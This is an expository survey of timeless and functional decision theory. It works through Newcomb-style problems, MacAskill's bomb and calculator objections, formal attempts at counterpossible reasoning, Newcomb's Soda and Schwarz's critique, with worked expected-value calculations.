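*Functional Decision Theory* adds an argument from the value of information. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an EDT agent about to play the transparent game would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, because with the boxes hidden it would take one box and usually get the million. This conflicts with the usual view among economists that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for receiving free information. An agent that follows the best policy has no use for a blindfold, because it can already ignore what it sees when doing so leads to a better outcome.

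Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, reaches a similar position from CDT. The theory it proposes keeps the causal notion of dependence, but agents choose policies and do not condition on observations made at certain times. Barnett concedes that this is counterintuitive but argues that it is an advantage when an agent has to give others reliable assurances, as the hitchhiker does.

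### The bomb

An agent that doesn't condition on its observations has to weigh possibilities it knows to be false, so it needs probabilities for them. Suppose that, before meeting either, the agent thought it was as likely to meet a malicious predictor as the generous one. On heads, the malicious predictor fines people $10,000 if they would pay the generous one on tails. The prize and the fine cancel, leaving only the cost of paying. The agent can't use the fact that it met the generous predictor to rule out the malicious one, because that fact is also an observation.

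MacAskill objects more directly, with a case in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent, put the bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and otherwise left both boxes empty. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion predictions, and left a note saying that it predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never deal with a predictor again, so she has no reputation to protect.

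EDT and CDT agents take Right and lose $100, as does a TDT agent who holds the sight of the bomb fixed. An FDT agent takes Left. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong, because the agent can see the bomb and knows what each act will lead to. He argues that someone who knows the outcome of every option should pick the one with the best outcome, and that a theory fails at something very basic if it recommends burning to death to save $100.

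Defenders of FDT reply that the problem describes a situation that almost never occurs. An agent disposed to take Left meets a bomb only if the predictor errs, which happens once in a trillion trillion games. In all the others she finds an empty box and keeps the $100 that an agent disposed to take Right always pays. Taking Left is the better policy unless she values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. *Functional Decision Theory* makes the same point about people who feel that they could just grab the visible thousand or skip paying the driver: "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents."

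The defenders can add that if the predictor's simulation saw the same bomb and read the same note, the agent can't conclude from seeing them that she is the real agent. If she is the simulated one, taking Left ensures that the real agent finds no bomb. Soares and Fallenstein describe policy selection in similar terms, as acting *as if* one couldn't tell an actual observation from somebody's prediction of it. But FDT recommends Left whether or not the simulation is conscious, so this uncertainty can't be the whole defence.

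MacAskill can grant that Left is the better policy, but he denies that this settles what to do in front of a live bomb. People who side with him here but would still pay Parfit's driver can point to a real difference between the cases. The traveller who pays in town confirms a correct prediction, whereas an agent who takes Left after seeing the bomb shows that the predictor made a mistake. But following the best policy except where the predictor has visibly made a mistake would lead her to place the bomb. If she shows a bomb to her simulation of the agent, she will see it take Right and will then put a bomb in the real box. The exception would save the agent's life once in a trillion trillion games and cost the agent $100 in nearly all the others, which MacAskill would presumably tell the agent to pay.

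## Which processes count as the same computation

Most of the cases so far specify whether the predictor followed the agent's reasoning. Outside a thought experiment, an agent would have to work this out for itself, because it can't use TDT to choose an action until someone has specified which processes depend on its output. Yudkowsky offers some guidance, but no general method, for anything between an exact copy of the agent and a blood test.

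### Leaving out the colour of the walls

The definition of a computation fixes all its inputs, so it is very strict if taken literally. An Andy who sees blue walls and an Andy who sees green ones have different inputs and therefore carry out different computations, and logic alone doesn't guarantee that they will give the same answer. Yet the predictor that ran Andy in rooms of every colour except green could still forecast him well. Yudkowsky explains that Andy's thoughts can mention the colour without his answer depending on it. In a red room, Andy might think that red must matter somehow, decide to account for it, and then take only the opaque box, and in a blue room he would think the same about blue. The predictor can therefore leave the colour out of its model and still get Andy's answer right.

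This method fails if Andy knows that the real room is green. He could then one-box in every other room, so that the predictor fills the box, and take both boxes in the green room.

Yudkowsky treats the carriers of Louie's gene similarly. Mary asks whether Mary should chew gum, and Norman asks whether Norman should. These questions are about different people, but they become the same question if Mary and Norman each say "I" instead of a name. Yudkowsky therefore represents both answers with a single logical node. He suggests that if agents calculated precisely enough, someone might even be able to prove that their answers match.

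Deciding how much detail to leave out of a description of a computation is hard. If we keep every detail, no two people carry out the same computation. If we describe everyone as "deciding what to do about two boxes", one-boxers and two-boxers carry out the same computation but get different answers, which the definition rules out. A good description keeps whatever affects the answer and drops the rest, but finding one requires already knowing a lot about how the agent decides.

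### Shortcuts and approximations

A predictor can work out an agent's decision through different steps from the agent's own. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the story of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose teacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw at once that the answer was 5050. The usual explanation is that he noticed 50 pairs that each add up to 101 (1 and 100, 2 and 99, and so on). Adding the numbers one at a time takes much longer but must give the same total.

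A predictor might have a similar shortcut for Andy. If someone can prove that the shortcut gives "one-box" exactly when Andy's reasoning does, the two outputs must have the same probability, and they can share a logical node. So TDT can treat two procedures as the same computation even if they have no steps in common. If Andy is only fairly confident that the predictor's method matches his reasoning in this way, he can add an ordinary variable for whether it does. The probability that it does is the g in the earlier calculations.

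Yudkowsky mentions the Rabin–Miller test to show that mathematicians already use shortcuts that only probably give the right answer. The test checks whether a number is prime by trying it against randomly chosen numbers called bases. A number that isn't prime passes for at most a quarter of the possible bases, so its chance of passing ten independent trials is at most 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million.

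Mathematicians have proved a limit on how often the Rabin–Miller test goes wrong, but nobody has proved one for a rough model of a person. For such a model, Yudkowsky offers only an arrow with a probability attached, which he calls "somewhat ad-hoc". He left building a decision theory without causal diagrams to others.

### Calculators with opposite signs

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* questions whether there is any fact about which computation a physical process carries out. MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If someone enters 7 × 8, the ordinary calculator shows 56 and the foreign one shows −56.

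MacAskill imagines two calculators that are identical except that the foreign one shows a minus sign where the other shows none, and none where the other shows one. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator finds the product and then reverses its sign, so the two machines run different algorithms. If people in the foreign country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. The circuits don't determine which description is right. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm likewise depends on how we choose to interpret its symbols. FDT would then recommend one-boxing under one interpretation and two-boxing under another. The same objection applies to TDT.

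One reply is that a TDT agent doesn't need to settle the question. Anyone who understands both machines can work out one display from the other. A diagram can represent this with a single node for 7 × 8 and an arrow to each display, where the arrow to the foreign display includes the change of sign.

Andy also doesn't need to interpret a predictor's output, as long as he knows how it controls whether the opaque box is filled. Suppose a simulation of Andy prints "two" if he would take one box and "one" if he would take both. If a robot fills the opaque box when it reads "two", the box will be full if Andy one-boxes, so he should one-box. If the robot instead fills the box when it reads "one", the box will be full if Andy *two-boxes*, so he should take both and leave with $1,001,000.

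In 2026, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* turned this kind of reply into a definition. Two functions match if relabelling their inputs and outputs turns one into the other. If f is the agent's function, g is the other function and r is the relabelling, then for every input x that has a label,

r(f(x)) = g(r(x))

For the calculators, r leaves the inputs unchanged and adds or removes the minus sign in the output. Several inputs or outputs may share a label, and some may have none. For example, all the ways of taking two boxes count as "two-boxing". Rooms of different colours can share a label too, so the definition also gives a precise version of Yudkowsky's advice about the walls.

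But relabelling needs limits, or almost anything will match. Suppose a lamp is on while Andy makes his choice. We can relabel "on" as "one-box" if he one-boxes and as "two-box" if he two-boxes. The lamp then matches his decision either way, but he can't learn anything about the box from it. A useful relabelling must be one the agent could find before knowing its own output. The calculators' relabelling meets this condition because the same change of sign works for every sum.

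With that restriction, the sign convention is no longer much of a problem for TDT. The definition is less helpful for a shrewd human predictor, whose rough model of the agent is right in some situations and wrong in others. Relabelling can't make this partial match exact, and we still need to know how much a partial match should count.

### Being nearly sure what one will choose

An agent also has evidence about its own output, such as Andy's guess at 7:59 that he was 60% likely to one-box. A TDT agent ignores this evidence, however strong, when it compares its options.

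Soares and Fallenstein give an example of what can go wrong if an agent uses such evidence in the comparison. The agent is almost certain to choose the worse of two actions, and would choose the better one only if cosmic rays had struck its hardware. To put figures on this, suppose the worse action pays $100, the better one pays $150, and repairing the damage would cost $200. An agent that conditions on its choice calculates:

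Worse action: $100

Better action: $150 − $200 = −$50

The agent chooses the worse action, as it expected to. It rates the better action poorly because only a damaged agent would choose that action, even though choosing it doesn't cause any damage.

A TDT agent holds the probability of damage fixed. If that probability is one in a million, the expected repair bill is 0.02 cents under both options, and the better action is still worth $50 more. The agent therefore chooses that action, and its prediction about itself is wrong.

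### Impossible suppositions

Topper (2020) points out in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that if an agent's decision function f gives the answer b in situation x, the agent still has to ask what would happen if f(x) = c, even though f(x) = c is impossible. Letting the agent toss a coin doesn't avoid this problem, because the function's output is then "toss a coin", and the agent still has to compare that with outputs the function doesn't give.

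Yudkowsky distinguishes situations we know to be impossible from situations that are impossible without our knowing it. He compares them to Fermat's Last Theorem after and before its proof. Before the proof, a mathematician could reason sensibly about what would follow if the theorem were false. Once she knew a proof, she could derive a contradiction from that assumption, and anything follows from a contradiction.

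A TDT agent that is still deliberating is like the mathematician before the proof, because it doesn't yet know which of its options are impossible. A CDT agent that imagines choosing differently from its exact copy is like the mathematician after the proof. This gives TDT a limited advantage, since both theories rely on impossible situations and differ only in what the agent knows about them. Topper treats "What will happen if I choose c?" and "What would have happened if I had chosen c?" as the same mathematical question. On Yudkowsky's account, an agent that has finished deliberating is less able to answer it.

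The advantage disappears if an agent can prove what it will do before it has compared its options. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and it proves that it will take the $5. In standard logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. The agent can therefore prove both "If I take the $10, I will get nothing" and "If I take the $10, I will get a million dollars." If it finds only the first proof and acts on it, it takes the $5, as it had proved it would, without making a logical error.

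Yudkowsky answers that a confident guess doesn't count as knowing. This answer applies to most people, but it is less reassuring for an agent that can read its own program and prove things about it.

The philosopher Kocurek argues that the problem of impossible suppositions arises only under a fairly strong assumption, which rarely applies to humans but may apply to artificial agents. A human who wonders what would happen if she one-boxed might avoid the problem because she doesn't know exactly which function her brain computes, so she can consistently suppose that it computes a different one. This isn't quite what TDT requires, because she would be imagining a different brain at the start, whereas a TDT agent holds its starting state fixed and varies only the output.

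### A graph of logical dependencies

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways to make these suppositions precise. (Philosophers call a supposition that couldn't be true "counterpossible".) They are trying to formalise updateless decision theory, but TDT also needs a precise account of such suppositions.

In the first attempt, the agent uses a graph of both physical causes and logical dependencies, much as Andy uses his diagram. This works well once somebody has supplied the graph.

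Their example is a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. With an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's action, the calculation is:

Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

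The agent should cooperate. But suppose it draws its graph by searching the world for exact copies of its algorithm. The opponent isn't an exact copy, so the search finds nothing and the graph has no arrow. The agent then gives the opponent the same probability q of cooperating under both options:

Cooperate: 2 × q

Defect: 3 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 2 × q + 1

Now the agent should defect. This one arrow reverses the advice, and the agent has no rule for deciding whether to draw it. The arrow's strength also matters, because cooperating is better only if the opponent's choice matches the agent's more than 75% of the time.

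Even exact copies can be hard to find. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm if someone had rewritten it in another programming language or deliberately disguised it. They also point out that even a complete graph needs a rule for following the consequences of a change. If the agent's output were different, the output of a program that copies it 80% of the time would be different too. To decide whether the same is true of an opponent that relies on a rough model of the agent and never refers to the agent's program, we need to know what it means for a change in one mathematical fact to affect another.

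### Searching for proofs

Their second attempt replaces the graph with a program that represents the whole environment, including the agent, and produces an outcome. The decision procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each action, it searches for a proof that if the agent's program outputs that action, the environment produces the outcome being considered. It chooses the first action for which it finds a proof. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

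Suppose the agent plays the same prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. The procedure starts with the best outcome, 3, and finds no proof that either action leads to it, because the copies can't make different choices. It then tries 2 and finds a proof that cooperating leads to that outcome, so the agent cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where the copy is, because any proof about the environment has to take the copy into account.

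The method fails on an even simpler case. Suppose an environment returns 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and we use the procedure to find which action would be best for a program that always outputs Low. We can prove in arithmetic that this program doesn't output High or Med. Every statement of the form "If the program outputs Med, then X" is therefore provable, for any X.

| Action | Actual payoff | Payoffs that arithmetic can prove would follow |
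|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 3, 2 and 1 |
| Med | 2 | 3, 2 and 1 |
| Low | 1 | 1 |

The procedure looks first for an action that leads to 3. If it checks Med before High, it finds a proof and wrongly names Med as the best action.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that this failure doesn't arise when the procedure analyses itself. Suppose there were a proof in arithmetic that the procedure won't choose Med. There would then also be a proof that choosing Med leads to the best outcome, and the procedure would find it. It would have to choose either Med, which contradicts the first proof, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. So either the procedure gets the best outcome, or there is no action that it can be proved not to take. In the second case, all the proofs it finds are genuine.

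Soares and Fallenstein are still uneasy about a method that works on itself but not on simpler programs. They ask whether it makes sense to say what would happen if a program that always outputs Low "chose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

The method also needs an unlimited ability to tell whether a proof exists, which is acceptable because it is intended to define the best action, not to be run. A more serious limitation is that it needs proofs of definite outcomes. Against the opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time, neither action guarantees a particular payoff, so the search finds nothing. The procedure then chooses whichever action comes first alphabetically. It therefore cooperates, but it would defect if defecting were called "betraying".

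Even when the proofs exist, the result can be poor. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Vladimir Slepnev, a human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise both receive nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9, expecting it to write 1. The agent can prove that writing 1 earns it $1 and that any higher number earns it nothing, so it writes 1, and the human gets $9 because the agent predicts him so well.

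Replacing proofs with probabilities would let the procedure handle uncertain outcomes. But if the procedure is certain that its program has one output, any other output has probability zero, and standard probability theory leaves conditioning on it undefined. Making the agent artificially unsure of its choice avoids this but brings back the cosmic-ray problem.

### Whether an agent could learn the dependencies

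Perhaps an agent could learn from experience which processes depend on its output, much as scientists learn about physical causes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* considers what an agent would need to observe under each decision theory. An EDT agent can watch similar agents in the same situation and record what they do and what they get. A CDT agent needs an experiment that randomly assigns acts to similar agents in a way the predictor can't foresee.

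The paper's graphs give each variable a second node, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its influences. For an agent's decision, the mechanism is the rule the agent follows. In a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code, we can imagine changing this rule in two ways. A *physical* change alters the program that one agent's machine runs, without affecting the other agent. A *logical* change alters what the source code produces wherever it runs, so it affects both agents. An agent defects if it considers physical changes and cooperates if it considers logical ones.

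Experimenters can make the physical change, but nobody knows how to make the logical one. They could replace the code in both machines, but that would only show how two agents with different code behave. The paper concludes that FDT has "an epistemic problem", because nobody can yet say how, even in principle, its agents could learn what they need to know. It concludes the same about a version of FDT that conditions on its observations, which is close to TDT as Yudkowsky first described it.

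The paper suggests *updateless* EDT as a substitute that avoids the problem. It conditions on the agent's whole decision rule rather than on what the agent has observed, so it needs only ordinary statistics about agents who follow different rules. A blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein shows how it differs from standard EDT. There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost an investing agent $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. He sends the agent a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse.

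Once the message arrives, paying would be a sign that there is no scandal, so a standard EDT agent pays $100 million to avoid the news that it has lost $150 million. An updateless EDT agent compares the two rules before taking the message into account:

Pay if asked: 99.6% × $100 million + 0.4% × $150 million = $100.2 million expected loss

Refuse if asked: 0.4% × $150 million = $0.6 million expected loss

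An updateless EDT agent refuses, as an FDT agent would, and doesn't need a theory of logical dependence to do so. The paper describes updateless EDT as "probably an adequate substitute" for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in cases that philosophers doubt are well defined. Its example is the smoking lesion, which is a significant exception for TDT because Yudkowsky designed TDT to recommend chewing gum as well as one-boxing.

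## Reasons for the selection and objections to it

Under a rule Yudkowsky calls *determinative symmetry*, an agent should take into account, when it chooses, anything it believes depends on the choice it is disposed to make. TDT treats this disposition as the output of the agent's decision computation. The rule leads a TDT agent to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction depends on that output, and to chew gum, because the gene doesn't.

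The rule covers ordinary effects too. Suppose Randy can press one of two buttons. The brown one pays him $1,000. The orange one pays him $10,000 but also cancels a $1,000,000 deposit due in his account on Wednesday. Randy knows about the deposit but doesn't consider it while deciding. He presses orange and ends up $991,000 worse off than if he had pressed brown. Yudkowsky thinks a CDT agent makes the same kind of mistake in Newcomb's problem, because it knows that the prediction depends on its disposition but doesn't use this when it chooses. A causal theorist will answer that taking two boxes, unlike pressing the orange button, doesn't make any money disappear.

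### Action-determined and decision-determined problems

Yudkowsky sorts problems by what determines the payoff in order to decide which comparisons between agents are fair. In an *action-determined* problem, the only thing about the agent that affects the payoff is what it has already done. The game in which the predictor watches the choice and then fills the box is an example.

In a *decision-determined* problem, the payoff may depend on what the agent does and on what it is disposed to choose, even before it chooses, but not on anything else about the agent, such as its genes, its age or its way of reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition matters twice, at 7 a.m. when the predictor decides whether to fill the box and at 8 a.m. when the agent acts. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, because an agent's act is the choice it was disposed to make. Chance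 can affect the payoff in both kinds of problem.

Past results don't show which kind of problem an agent faces. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B for a month. People with a certain genotype would be ill for only a day after taking B, but none of them has tried it. The payoff depends on both choice and genotype, although the record suggests that it depends only on choice. Someone who knows she has that genotype should take B.

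Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem wasn't decision-determined either. His predictor left the opaque box empty if it expected the agent to decide by tossing a coin, so the payoff depended partly on how the agent chose. Yudkowsky drops the coin-toss condition.

He accepts that no agent can do better than a CDT agent on action-determined problems. He objects that CDT also prescribes choices in the wider class of problems, where other agents can do better.

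### An agent that nobody can beat

For the wider class, Yudkowsky defines an ideal agent called Gloria. The argument that nobody can beat her is short:

1. In a decision-determined problem, each disposition leads to the same possible payoffs, with the same probabilities, for every agent who has it.
2. Each disposition therefore has one expected utility. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, being disposed to one-box is worth $900,000 and being disposed to two-box is worth $101,000.
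3. Gloria knows these figures and always has the disposition with the highest one.
4. Any other agent also has some disposition and gets the expected utility that goes with it, which can't be higher than hers.

A lucky two-boxer may leave with more money than Gloria on a given day, but nobody does better than her on average. The argument is almost true by definition, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim it shows that Gloria is rational. He intends TDT to match her choices but can't prove that it does, because he has no formal algorithm.

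Yudkowsky also offers an argument meant to appeal to causal theorists. A decision theory is *reflectively consistent* if agents who follow it never wish they followed a different one. Reena, a CDT agent who can make binding resolutions, expects to meet predictors but doesn't know what games they will play. Like any CDT agent, she would commit to one-boxing before a predictor examines her. She can't plan for each game separately, so she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do, and Yudkowsky concludes that she thereby turns herself into Gloria.

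CDT is reflectively inconsistent, because it recommends its own replacement, but the replacement isn't TDT. By Reena's own reasoning, her resolution can't affect a predictor who examined her yesterday, so she has no reason to apply it to that predictor. She will copy Gloria only with predictors who examine her after she makes the resolution, and will go on two-boxing with the rest.

The online essay *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* rejects the principle that an agent's successive choices should add up to the best overall plan. It argues that an agent controls only its present choice, so what would happen if it chose differently at other times is irrelevant to what it should do now. On this view, Reena can be right to commit to one box in advance and also right to take both if she never had the chance to commit. The essay notes a remaining puzzle, because the best-plan principle also fails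 in a case called Newcomb Insurance, where one might have expected it to hold.

### A dependence of one in ten thousand

Few people meet an excellent predictor. Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't matter, because if other people's treatment of us depends on our dispositions even to a degree of 0.0001, CDT's figures are wrong. Suppose that being disposed to one-box raises the chance that the opaque box contains $1 million by that amount. The increase is worth $100, so two-boxing is better by $900, not by the $1,000 that a CDT agent calculates. A TDT agent and a CDT agent would both still take both boxes. If the transparent box held only $50, the TDT agent would leave it and the CDT agent would take it.

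A causal theorist can accept the extra 0.0001 chance of a million and still defend the figures, because they are meant to measure what the act brings about, and the act doesn't bring about that extra chance. But before the prediction, even a CDT agent would pay up to $50 for a device that forced it to leave the $50 behind. A TDT agent gets the same benefit without paying for a device.

Yudkowsky says an agent should not ignore such a dependence, however small, because taking it into account has no downside on other problems. This is true of an ideal agent, but a person has to spend effort estimating the dependence.

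Another reply is that people mostly judge us by our past behaviour, and CDT agents already protect their reputations. But suppose a CDT agent plays exactly five rounds against an accurate predictor that anticipates its reasoning. The agent would like to one-box four times and then take both boxes in the fifth round, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty in that round. With no future reward to protect, the agent also two-boxes in the fourth round, and the same reasoning works back to the first. It collects $5,000, while an agent who one-boxes every time collects $5,000,000.

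### What the rule leaves out

In a decision-determined problem, an agent's reasoning affects the payoff only through its choice, so TDT gives no weight to the reasoning itself. For example, someone who takes one box because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet gets the same million as Gloria.

The time at which the agent decides doesn't matter either. Yudkowsky tests this with a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. Half the people in a blind trial drink a soda that gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other half drink one that makes them want vanilla. The experimenters later give $1,000,000 to everyone who drank the chocolate soda. They also give $1,000 to anyone who eats vanilla ice cream. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. An EDT agent who has drunk one of the sodas and is now choosing an ice cream calculates:

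Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

If the agent could commit itself before drinking anything, its choice would tell it nothing about the soda:

Chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

Vanilla: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

An EDT agent would commit to vanilla in advance but choose chocolate on the spot. CDT and TDT agents choose vanilla at both times. In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent changes its answer instead, since it would commit in advance to taking one box but takes both on the spot.

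The EDT agent can object that its early decision differs from its later one because it carries different news, and the CDT agent can object that its early decision has different effects. Yudkowsky replies that the payoff for each choice is the same no matter when the agent makes it, and that anyone who dismisses the EDT agent's objection should also dismiss the CDT agent's. He also put both problems to four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. All four chose vanilla, and three of them took one box while the fourth took both. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people who take one box aren't necessarily using evidential reasoning.

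Ignoring the time of the predictor's move also protects a TDT agent from an odd incentive. Suppose the predictor acts before the choice 90% of the time and after it 10% of the time. A CDT agent who doesn't know which will happen takes one box, because a 10% chance of causing a million is worth far more than $1,000. If the predictor is accurate, the agent gets the million. Now a friend offers, before the predictor has done anything, to tell the agent when it will move. If the agent hears "before", it will take both boxes and get $1,000:

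Told: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900

Not told: $1,000,000

The CDT agent should pay up to $899,100 to keep the friend quiet. A TDT agent one-boxes whatever the friend says.

The rule also leaves out whether a choice *seems* rational. Yudkowsky imagines Abby, who chooses sensibly unless she has exactly four options, in which case she takes the first in alphabetical order. Anything else feels absurd to her. From the options below, she picks the last, because "eight" comes first alphabetically:

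- Fifty percent chance of winning $1,000
- Ninety percent chance of winning $10,000
- Ten percent chance of winning $10
- Eight percent chance of winning $100

Abby's choice is worth $8 on average. Without the third option, which she would never want, she would take the second, worth $9,000 on average. Abby can conclude from this that her sense of absurdity is part of the problem. Yudkowsky thinks Gibbard and Harper should likewise distrust their feeling that it is absurd to leave a visible thousand dollars behind.

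Comparing two-boxers with Abby helps him less than he suggests. Abby loses money however we count it. Whether two-boxers lose money depends on whether we compare them with other people or with what they would have got from the same boxes, and each side has its own intuition about which of these comparisons matters.

### How an agent describes its own options

A TDT agent's forecasts remain correct if it tries the other option once out of curiosity, because an accurate predictor foresees the experiment. They also match what an observer would expect on seeing the agent choose. *Functional Decision Theory* contrasts such an agent with Carl, a CDT agent who has just two-boxed against a perfect predictor. When asked what would have happened if he had taken one box, Carl says he would have left with nothing, which implies that the perfect predictor would have made a mistake.

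Newcomb's Soda shows that these two arguments can't support TDT by themselves. An observer who sees someone choose chocolate should give a 90% chance that she drank the chocolate soda. A TDT agent considering chocolate puts the chance at 50%, so her description of that option doesn't match the observer's, while an EDT agent's does. The TDT agent's forecast may also fail the test of trying the other option, because if the soda causes the sudden curiosity about chocolate, people who act on it will usually have drunk the chocolate soda.

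TDT's defenders can answer, as they do about the gum-chewing gene, that the right observer already knows the agent's starting state, including which soda she drank, but not what she will decide. From her choice he can then learn what an accurate predictor predicted, but nothing new about the soda. With this observer the argument supports TDT, but it relies on the separation between causes and computations that it was supposed to justify.

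Mismatched descriptions can lead to losses. *Functional Decision Theory* shows this with an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death says he is coming for the man tomorrow, and the man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death works from an appointment book based on perfect predictions. Suppose survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000.

A CDT agent who expects to stay in Damascus also expects Death to be there, so Aleppo looks better. Once it expects to flee, Damascus looks better. The philosopher James Joyce has proposed a way to settle this kind of instability. It leaves the agent 50.05% confident that it will stay, at which point both options look equally good:

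Stay: 0.4995 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

Flee: 0.5005 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $499,500

Yet the agent also believes that Death will be wherever it goes. Now someone offers to sell it, for $1, a truly random coin whose result even Death can't predict. Letting the coin choose the city gives a genuine 50% chance of survival:

Toss the coin: 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This is no better than the value the CDT agent calculates for its other options, so the agent won't pay the dollar. A TDT agent treats Death's appointment as depending on its output. It values staying at $0 and fleeing at −$1,000, so it buys the coin.

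Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that such cases are a problem for causal decision theorists. He says most of them don't accept that causal decision theory gives the wrong answer in a similar case called Dicing with Death. They still have to explain why an agent who expects to die should refuse to pay a dollar for an even chance of survival.

### Whether the richer agent chose better

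The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. Yudkowsky suggests that decision theorists should find the agents who consistently do best and ask whether those agents' way of choosing makes sense. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he claimed that TDT, properly set up, would give "systematically winning answers" to 95% of the Newcomb-style problems he had seen in the literature.

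Wealth alone can't show which choice is right. In Newcomb's Soda, people who eat chocolate average $900,000 and people who eat vanilla average $101,000, but TDT still recommends vanilla. The chocolate eaters are richer because more of them drank the soda that pays more. The argument works only if everyone who makes the same choice faces the same chances, whatever else is true of them.

Gibbard and Harper answered that if someone richly rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Yudkowsky agrees that a predictor could do this. For example, it might hate the followers of some theory Q and leave the box empty for all of them. Their losses would not be evidence against Q, and they would have no reason to leave the thousand dollars behind. But Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reason for taking it. *Functional Decision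 Theory* adds that calling one-boxing irrational assumes the point in dispute.

Joyce gives a better answer by imagining Rachel, who takes the thousand, and Irene, who leaves it and is rich. Rachel admits that she wishes she were Irene's type, but says this is a wish for Irene's options. Irene was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel was choosing between nothing and $1,000. Rachel did as well as she could with her options, while Irene gave up $1,000 she could have had.

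Yudkowsky replies that Rachel needs to envy only Irene's disposition to take one box, not her genes or upbringing. This distinguishes Rachel from someone who chews gum and wishes she had different genes. The reply doesn't refute Joyce, who can still say that Rachel's disposition was already settled when the predictor examined her. That leaves the original disagreement about Newcomb's problem, which is whether she should treat her disposition as settled while she decides.

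Schwarz likewise argues that which theory does better depends on how we measure success. Averaged over a population, selfish followers of FDT often do better than selfish followers of CDT, because they face better situations. He prefers to compare how well each theory's followers do in a given situation, however it came about. By that measure, two-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem.

Schwarz's main example is blackmail. Someone can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer who predicts people very reliably but not perfectly. An FDT agent refuses, as in Soares and Fallenstein's virus case. Schwarz thinks this is insane when the demand has already arrived. A TDT agent who holds the demand fixed pays, so the example counts against TDT only if the agent recomputes its observations for each option, as it may need to do to leave the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's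 problem.

Schwarz also suggests changing what agents care about as another way to make them cooperate and resist threats. In his prisoner's dilemma, two clones get 5 years each if both confess and 1 year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. Suppose one clone cares about both sentences equally. If the other stays silent, the total is 2 years if she stays silent too and 10 if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is 10 either way. A CDT agent with these values can therefore stay silent without giving up CDT. Similarly, a CDT agent with enough pride would refuse to pay a blackmailer.

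This may explain how evolution could produce cooperative people without giving them anything like TDT. It doesn't help an agent whose values are already fixed, and Schwarz accepts that his caring CDT agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He thinks such situations practically never arise. *Functional Decision Theory* says they are common, and gives the example of ten people who will each receive $1,000,000 if every one of them pays $1,000 to vote. CDT agents who expect the others to stay at home won't vote, while FDT agents who know they all reason alike will.

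### Problems that single out one theory

Yudkowsky excludes problems that reward a particular way of thinking. In one, a being that can read thoughts will kill a parent's daughter unless the parent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. A parent who could rewrite her own mind to choose this way should do so, but this doesn't show that choosing alphabetically is wise in general.

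A case from online discussions of TDT in 2012 is harder to exclude. The predictor simulates a TDT agent facing this same problem, rather than examining the player, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The transparent box holds $1,000 as usual.

A TDT player knows that the simulated agent runs the same computation as it does. If that computation outputs "two-box", the opaque box will be empty, so the player one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. A CDT player can work out that the simulated agent one-boxed and that the opaque box is full, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If the transparent box held almost a million dollars, the CDT player would get nearly twice as much as the TDT player.

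| Player | Payoff for one-boxing | Payoff for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

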